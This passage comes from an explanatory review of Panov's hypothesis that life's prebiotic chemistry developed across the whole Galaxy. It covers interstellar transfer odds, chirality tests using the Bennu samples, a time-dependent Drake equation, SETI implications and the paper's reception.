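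The odds fall much further because most interstellar objects were never part of a planet's surface, and few pass close enough to another planet to hit it. Kakharov and Loeb estimate that an object from an inhabited system has about a 2 × 10⁻²⁹ chance of delivering living cells to a rocky planet in the habitable zone, under their most optimistic assumption about how closely objects approach stars. They do not calculate a rate for the Galaxy, because they don't know how many systems are inhabited and have not yet matched the supply of objects to the delivery odds.

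A rough calculation from their figures still puts this far short of a wave. Their estimate for objects the size of the comet 3I/ATLAS implies that each star ejects about 5 × 10¹⁷ bodies with a radius of 50 metres or more. An inhabited system would then seed about 10⁻¹¹ other planets, but a wave needs at least one. Panov points out that chemical systems are hardier than cells, but even if they always survived the flight, the figure would rise only about a millionfold, to roughly one planet for every 80,000 source systems. The calculation can't rule out a wave, because smaller rocks could add to this and the odds of a rock carrying such systems are little more than guesses. But it does show that survival in space, the one step Panov argues for, is not the only obstacle.

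In a separate estimate for molecules, Kakharov and Loeb find that 14% to 55% of amino acid traces survive the journey, depending on the lifetime they assume. That supports Panov's view that molecules travel better than organisms, though an amino acid is only an ingredient of the kind of system he has in mind. Arrival is also a problem, because a direct impact at 60 km/s releases hundreds of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, according to *Prospects for Panspermia via Interstellar Objects like 3I/ATLAS* (2026). Natural transfer also needs liquid water, or some process that exposes the cargo near the object's surface.

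The simpler idea that life itself came to the Earth from older planets faces the same difficulties. *Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth* (2026) puts the expected number of seedings of the Earth by rocks from the Galaxy's general population of stars at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, multiplied by an unknown seeding factor. *Galactic Panspermia* (2018), by contrast, finds combinations of assumptions that would fill the Galaxy with life-bearing objects. But it counts objects that planetary systems capture, and these would still have to reach a planet with the life they carry intact.

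Transfer could also be easier in some parts of the Galaxy than in others. In *Panspermia in a Milky Way-like Galaxy*, Gobat, Hong and colleagues (2021) calculated the relative chance of transfer for each of nearly a million "star particles" in a simulated galaxy, where each particle stood for millions of stars. They judged a range of less than about 30 parsecs (100 light years) to be the most realistic for natural transfer. Habitability varied by only about 5% across most of the galaxy, while the chance of transfer varied by several orders of magnitude and was highest in the crowded inner regions. Even when they set the total chance of transfer equal to total habitability, transfer outweighed local origins in only 3% of the star particles.

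This is evidence against an even spread through the disc, but it tests Panov's wave only indirectly. Gobat and colleagues used a single snapshot of the galaxy, so the stars do not move, and they counted only direct transfers from planets where life could have arisen, not relays. They also assumed the chemistry takes roughly 0.1 billion years. If it takes 6 billion, local origins are much rarer and transfer matters more by comparison. Several of their factors are unknown constants, so their model can compare regions but can't give a transfer time.

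### A billion linked planets

Panov also argues that a galactic process would make life more likely on each planet, an argument he credits to a private communication from G. A. Skorobogatov in 2004. If life took a billion billion years to arise on an isolated planet, it would first appear somewhere among a billion suitable planets after about a billion years. If it then spread to the rest, linking the planets would have raised each one's chance of life a billionfold.

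The calculation holds only if a success on one planet reaches all the others. A planet's chance rises roughly in proportion to the number of planets whose successes can reach it, so if each success reaches one other planet, the chance only doubles. If transfer is as rare as the figures from Kakharov and Loeb suggest, the gain is almost zero.

Exchanging unfinished chemistry between planets makes a difference when life needs several unlikely steps. If it needs only one, finished life could spread from the first planet just as well. Suppose there are two steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance on any given planet. Among a billion isolated planets, the chance that both happen on the same planet is only about one in a thousand. If the planets share everything, the first step happens on about a thousand of them, all billion receive the result, and the second step then happens on about a thousand.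 If each success reaches only a thousand other planets, about one planet completes both steps. Partial exchange can therefore help a great deal, but it has to extend well beyond a few neighbours.

In 2011 Panov wrote that the huge volume of evolving matter could make chemistry in the Galaxy much faster than on any one planet. This speed-up is hard to reconcile with his dates. If an isolated planet needs 6 billion years to produce life, a linked Galaxy should have produced it much sooner, well before 4 billion years ago. Panov could instead take the 6 billion years as the time the linked Galaxy needed, but an isolated planet would then need far longer, and the scaling law can't be used to work out how much longer.

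### One chemistry and one handedness

Panov's hypothesis predicts that life throughout the Galaxy has the same chemical base and chirality, and he calls this a critical test. The discovery of life on an Earth-like planet with right-handed amino acids, or with a quite different genetic chemistry, would refute the hypothesis. He makes an exception for planets with sharply different conditions, where separate kinds of life could exist without competing, and the 2011 version limits the prediction to "the same or similar physical conditions". This limit is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because someone would have to decide how similar the conditions must be.

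A match would prove much less than a mismatch. If each planet's handedness were a matter of chance, a second living planet would match ours half the time, and it would take seven matches in a row to bring the odds of coincidence below 1%. Even a long run of matches would not single out Panov's mechanism, because fully formed life spreading from one planet would produce the same uniformity, and so would a law of physics that favoured one mirror form. Opposite-handed life on Mars would be much more informative than matching life, which could have travelled between Mars and the Earth on a meteorite.

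The test also depends on when handedness arose. *Stable Nitrogen Isotope Analysis of Amino Acids by Orbitrap Mass Spectrometry* notes that it is still an open question whether life needed one-handed molecules to begin or produced them afterwards. If life produced them afterwards, planets that shared all their earlier chemistry could still have ended up with opposite forms.

Lin and Loeb propose a test based on where inhabited planets are found, rather than on handedness. If life is still spreading, inhabited planets should form clusters. In a favourable case, about 25 inhabited planets on one side of the sky and 25 lifeless ones on the other would be enough to show it. Under Panov's hypothesis, the spread ended billions of years ago, so nearly every suitable planet should have life and there should be no clusters. A survey of planetary atmospheres that found many suitable planets without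 life would be evidence against his hypothesis.

Uniform handedness could also come from the material that forms planets. Some meteorites contain more left-handed than right-handed amino acids, so molecules from space might have given life its bias. Meteorites pick up contamination on the ground, but the OSIRIS-REx spacecraft avoided most of this by bringing 121.6 grams of the asteroid Bennu to Earth in a sealed capsule. Glavin, Dworkin and colleagues (2025), in *Abundant ammonia and nitrogen-rich soluble organic matter*, identified 33 amino acids in the samples, including 14 of the 20 that life on Earth uses in proteins. The non-protein amino acids that have mirror forms were all present in equal or nearly equal mixtures of left- and right-handed molecules. Valine, which does occur in proteins, had a left-handed excess of about 34%, but left-handed valine also appeared in the blank test,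 so laboratory contamination may explain the excess.

Later measurements by Baczynski, Mcintosh and colleagues (2026) agree. In *Multiple formation pathways for amino acids in the early Solar System*, they report a ratio of right-handed to left-handed glutamic acid of 0.9 ± 0.1 in Bennu, compared with 0.5 ± 0.1 in the Murchison meteorite. They also found that, oddly, the two forms in Bennu contain different proportions of heavy nitrogen, so the two must have formed, or later changed, under different conditions.

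Samples from the asteroid Ryugu show no bias either, and National Geographic's *This asteroid is spilling secrets about the origin of life on Earth* concludes that biology probably acquired its handedness on Earth. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the samples weaken the idea that asteroids supplied the bias but don't rule out a one-handed chemical system, or an organism, arriving from another planet.

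Bennu's equal mixtures of left- and right-handed molecules don't support Panov's hypothesis, since ordinary chemistry without life also produces equal mixtures. They may even count slightly against it. By Panov's dates, prebiological chemistry had already been developing in the Galaxy for more than 5 billion years when the Solar System formed about 4.6 billion years ago. Glavin and colleagues trace Bennu's ammonia to a cold interstellar cloud or the outer part of the disc around the young Sun, and Osmanov expects such clouds to trap dust from planets. An excess of one hand in Bennu could therefore have been a trace of that earlier chemistry, although the asteroid might contain too little planetary dust for the excess to be detectable.

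## Consequences for SETI and the reception of the paper

If Panov is right, life is common in the Galaxy and has much the same chemistry everywhere. The prospects for finding intelligence are less clear, because the hypothesis covers only the steps up to the first organisms.

A shared start also affects how old other civilisations are likely to be. Most Earth-like planets are probably older than the Earth, by nearly 2 billion years on average according to a 2001 estimate by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver. If life arose separately on each planet, many civilisations could be a billion years or more ahead of us. Under Panov's hypothesis, life could not start earlier on the older planets because it depended on the same galaxy-wide chemical process. This fits Panov's view that life on Earth may be among the most advanced in the Galaxy.

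Some civilizations would still have a head start on others, because the chemistry needs 0.2 to 0.3 billion years to spread and evolution from microbes to radio telescopes may take much longer on one planet than on another. A spacecraft moving at 1% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy's disc in about 10 million years. So even if life began everywhere at once, it would still be puzzling that we see no sign of anyone else. This is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was.

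The idea of a single start had a precedent in Soviet SETI research. According to *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space* (2019), the radio astronomer V. S. Troitsky proposed that life arose only once, during a short period of cosmic history, on every planet in the universe that was ready for it. Panov's version is more modest because it covers only one galaxy, and it offers the exchange of material between planets as a physical reason for the timing.

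### A Drake equation that changes with time

SETI researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations in the Galaxy with a formula that the American astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R* is the average number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of suitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the shares of planets on which life appears, becomes intelligent and starts to communicate. L is the number of years a civilisation communicates. If one such civilisation appears every year and communicates for 1,000 years, the Galaxy contains 1,000 of them at any time.

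This reasoning assumes a steady state, in which new civilisations have been appearing at the same rate for a long time. But the Galaxy once had no civilisations. The formula also leaves out how long evolution takes, so a star that formed last year counts as much as one that formed 5 billion years ago.

Panov (2018), in *Dynamical generalizations of the Drake equation*, replaced the product with an integral that changes with time. He had published a Russian version in 2007 and wrote the English one for a conference in 2011. In its simplified form, the number of civilisations T years after the Galaxy's disc began to form is:

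N(T) = ∫ dM α(M) F(M) ∫ dτ b(τ) ∫ dω R(T − τ − ω) L(ω)

If a civilisation at time T has been communicating for ω years and appeared τ years after its star formed, the star formed at T − τ − ω. Panov therefore starts with R, the rate of star formation at that date. He multiplies it by b(τ), the probability that a civilisation takes τ years to appear, and by L(ω), the probability that it is still communicating after ω years. F(M) describes how many stars have mass M, and α(M) is the probability that such a star ever provides the right conditions. The integral adds up all the combinations, leaving out civilisations whose stars would already have burned out. If stars form at a constant rate and last for ever, and civilisations develop quickly, the integral reduces to Drake's formula.

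Panov assumed that a civilisation lasts 1,000 years on average, which is negligible beside billions of years of evolution. The number of civilisations at any date is therefore roughly proportional to the rate of star formation one development time earlier. In the data he used, star formation peaked about 5 billion years after the disc began to form. With a development time of about 5 billion years, the number of civilisations peaks around year 10 billion. This peak is broad enough to include the present, which Panov puts at year 12 billion.

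We can learn little from the height of this peak because it is proportional to the average lifetime and to the chance of suitable conditions, and Panov had to choose both without evidence. The timing is more informative because it depends mainly on the history of star formation and the development time.

### Before or after the peak

A galactic origin of life changes the calculation, because planets of different ages acquire life at the same time. Panov placed this burst of life 6 billion years after the disc began to form and again allowed about 5 billion years for civilisations to develop. Their number then peaks about 11 billion years after the disc began to form, which was a billion years ago. Yet he concludes that we could be living before or after the peak.

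The development time is the main source of uncertainty because we know it for only one planet. Each extra billion years of development delays the peak by the same amount. The second row of the table is Panov's own case, and the other rows change one or both of his figures.

| Life appears (billion years after the disc began to form) | Development time (billion years) | Peak (billion years after the disc began to form) | Where the present falls |
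|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 billion years after the peak |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | 1 billion years after the peak |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | At the peak |
| 6 | 7 | 13 | 1 billion years before the peak |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | At the peak |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 1 billion years before the peak |

The last two rows are included because Panov's dates in this model differ from those in his 2005 paper. In the 2005 paper, the disc was about 10 billion years old, so 6 billion years of chemistry ended 4 billion years ago, when life appeared on Earth. In this model the disc is 12 billion years old, so the same 6 billion years end 6 billion years ago, before the Sun existed. Panov therefore treats the Earth in this model as a planet that acquired life after the burst, so his scaling law no longer starts with the origin of life.

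Keeping the origin of life at 4 billion years ago puts the burst at year 8 billion. With Panov's development time, the peak is then a billion years in the future and we are among the early civilisations, as the 2005 paper suggests. If the burst was at year 6 billion, we are latecomers. Earth took about 4 billion years to get from the first life to radio. If that is typical, a burst at year 8 billion puts us at the peak.

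Even at the peak, civilisations could be far apart. Suppose that each of Panov's billion suitable planets produces one civilisation, at dates spread over a billion years. One appears every year, and if each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist at once. Scattered evenly over the disc, they would typically be about 1,400 light years from their nearest neighbour, so most would be gone before a reply could arrive. If only one planet in a thousand gets that far, there is on average one civilisation in the whole Galaxy at a time. (These are rough calculations from Panov's figures.)

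### When civilisations find each other

The model so far assumes that civilisations have no effect on one another. Panov also worked out a second model, in which a civilisation that finds a partner survives longer and gets better at finding others. Without contact, a civilisation in this model lasts about 1,000 years and can communicate over about 400 light years.

Panov let the rate at which civilisations appear rise slowly. At first there are fewer than 2,000 civilisations, and hardly any find a partner. When the rate reaches about 1.35 a year, the chance of finding a partner is still only about 5%, but this is enough to start a runaway increase. The number of civilisations grows about tenfold, and each has about ten partners. If the rate then falls below 1.35, contact continues for a long time because it keeps the existing civilisations going.

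This gives the date of the peak some practical importance. A burst of life would temporarily raise the rate at which civilisations appear. If that pushed the Galaxy past the threshold, a network of contacts could survive after the peak had passed, and we would benefit from being latecomers. But Panov doesn't combine the two models this way, and the threshold depends on formulas he chose for illustration, such as one in which a civilisation's lifetime grows with the square of a single number representing its "quality".

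Panov expects any civilisation we detect to have outlived its own singularity. Our technological period has lasted only a few decades and we have sent few messages, so a search would almost certainly miss a civilisation at our stage. In his article on post-singular civilisations, Panov argues that survivors must have learned to restrain aggression and consumption. They would therefore have modest energy supplies and use narrow beams, which we would miss unless one happened to point at us. This is his answer to the Fermi paradox. He thinks they would be keen to communicate, because their own science would be yielding fewer discoveries and messages from elsewhere would give them something new to study. The full argument depends on the scaling law holding on every planet with intelligent life, but not on a galactic origin of life. Even without the scaling law, any search is more likely to find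 civilisations that transmit for a long time.

### Synchronisation by catastrophe

Civilisations could also appear at about the same time without any exchange between planets. In 1999 the astrophysicist James Annis suggested that gamma-ray bursts, brief and extremely powerful cosmic explosions, had repeatedly wiped out complex life across large parts of the Galaxy. Because such bursts have become rarer, many planets may only recently have had enough uninterrupted time for intelligence to evolve.

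Later simulations of a billion stars support the logic of this idea. In them, intelligence could take anywhere from 100 million to 100 billion years to evolve, and catastrophes became less frequent over billions of years. Each catastrophe had a fixed chance of forcing evolution on a planet to start again. When that chance was high, hardly any civilisations were much older than ours, even though many planets were much older than Earth.

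In Panov's hypothesis, life evolves in step on different planets because it starts on them together, whereas Annis proposes that the gamma-ray bursts that interrupt evolution become rare everywhere at about the same time. Annis's mechanism does not require fragile chemical systems to travel between stars. Its main weakness is that researchers disagree about how much of the Galaxy a single burst can harm. Both ideas suggest that simple life is widespread and that very old civilisations are rare, so neither observation would help to choose between them. Panov's own chemical test might help, because Annis's idea allows life to begin independently in many places, with unrelated chemistries.

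### How other researchers have used the paper

*Scaling Laws in Biological Evolution*, the abstract of a 2006 talk by the astrochemist Sydney Leach, discusses two kinds of scaling law. One kind relates measurements of living things, as when Max Kleiber plotted the metabolic rates of mammals and birds against their body mass in 1932. Leach calls this "real science". The other describes the acceleration of history, and Leach associates it with Panov, Snooks, Kapitza and the American historian Henry Adams. He finds many of their premises debatable and describes those behind the estimates about the origin of life as "frankly on the borderline of science fiction". This must refer mainly to Panov, the only one of the four whom Leach describes as extending the law to the time before life.

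Leach nevertheless recommended the studies as a subject for debate, and the abstract doesn't identify a particular mistake. But the contrast with Kleiber's law is fair, because anyone who doubts that law can measure another species, while Panov has only one planet's history to work with.

Big History authors were more enthusiastic, mainly about the curve. The name "Snooks–Panov Algorithm" already appears in Panov's 2005 paper, but "Snooks–Panov vertical" became more common. Nazaretyan (2018) explains in *The Polyfurcation Century* that the latter name comes from the shape of the graph, which turns into a vertical line at the singularity. The name suits Panov's curve better than Snooks's exponential trend, which never becomes vertical.

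Panov took his criteria for choosing turning points from Nazaretyan, so Nazaretyan's support isn't independent. Nazaretyan also draws stronger conclusions from the curve than Panov does. *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (Nazaretyan, 2017) argues that the curve's regularity rules out meteorites, volcanoes and changes of climate as explanations for the great extinctions, including the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The curve doesn't justify this conclusion, because Panov allows each date to move by up to 30%, and a single impact could easily fall close to the line by chance. Nor does the curve weaken the evidence for an impact at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, which comes from rocks and a crater.

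Nazaretyan also accepts a cosmic origin of life, but a simpler one than Panov's. He thinks that a living cell is too improbable to have arisen more than once, and that meteorites carried the first organisms to all suitable planets within one galactic year. In the 2017 article he cites the palaeontologist A. Yu. Rozanov for this and Panov for the curve. Because the organisms are already alive when they travel, his account leaves out Panov's most distinctive idea, that planets shared their unfinished chemistry. He keeps Panov's date, though, writing that cosmic evolution stopped slowing down and began to accelerate about 10 billion years ago, on its way to organic molecules and life. That is when Panov's extrapolation puts the start of the chemistry.

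Dobrolyubov (2019), in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase*, discusses the "Snooks–Panov vertical" in order to criticise it. He argues that anyone who calculates a singularity should measure the same quantity throughout, such as the number of people or the number of transistors on a chip. Panov's list instead combines events as different as the Cambrian explosion and the arrival of electricity. Dobrolyubov accepts that technology is accelerating, but he proposes a different formula for the turning points of society since farming began:

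T(n) = −11214 + 1893n

Here T(n) is the calendar year of turning point number n. The turning points are evenly spaced, 1,893 years apart, and the eighth, in AD 3930, is the transition to a single global society. Panov's list has seven turning points from farming to 1950, and the gaps between them shrink from thousands of years to little more than a century.

*SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space*, a history of Russian SETI research, describes Panov's work under the origin of life, next to Troitsky's. It reports his main conclusions but doesn't assess them. For the hypothesis of a galaxy-wide origin of life, it cites two of his Russian articles, from 2007 and 2014, rather than the 2005 paper. Citations of the 2005 paper alone therefore understate the interest in his ideas about panspermia. In 2017, a yearbook of globalisation studies reprinted his 2015 article on the galactic hypothesis.

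Researchers who model panspermia can also assume that the chemical stage was short rather than long. Gobat and colleagues needed this assumption to compare local origins of life with transfer between stars. They did not test it against a longer stage, so their results are not evidence against Panov's figure of 6 billion years.
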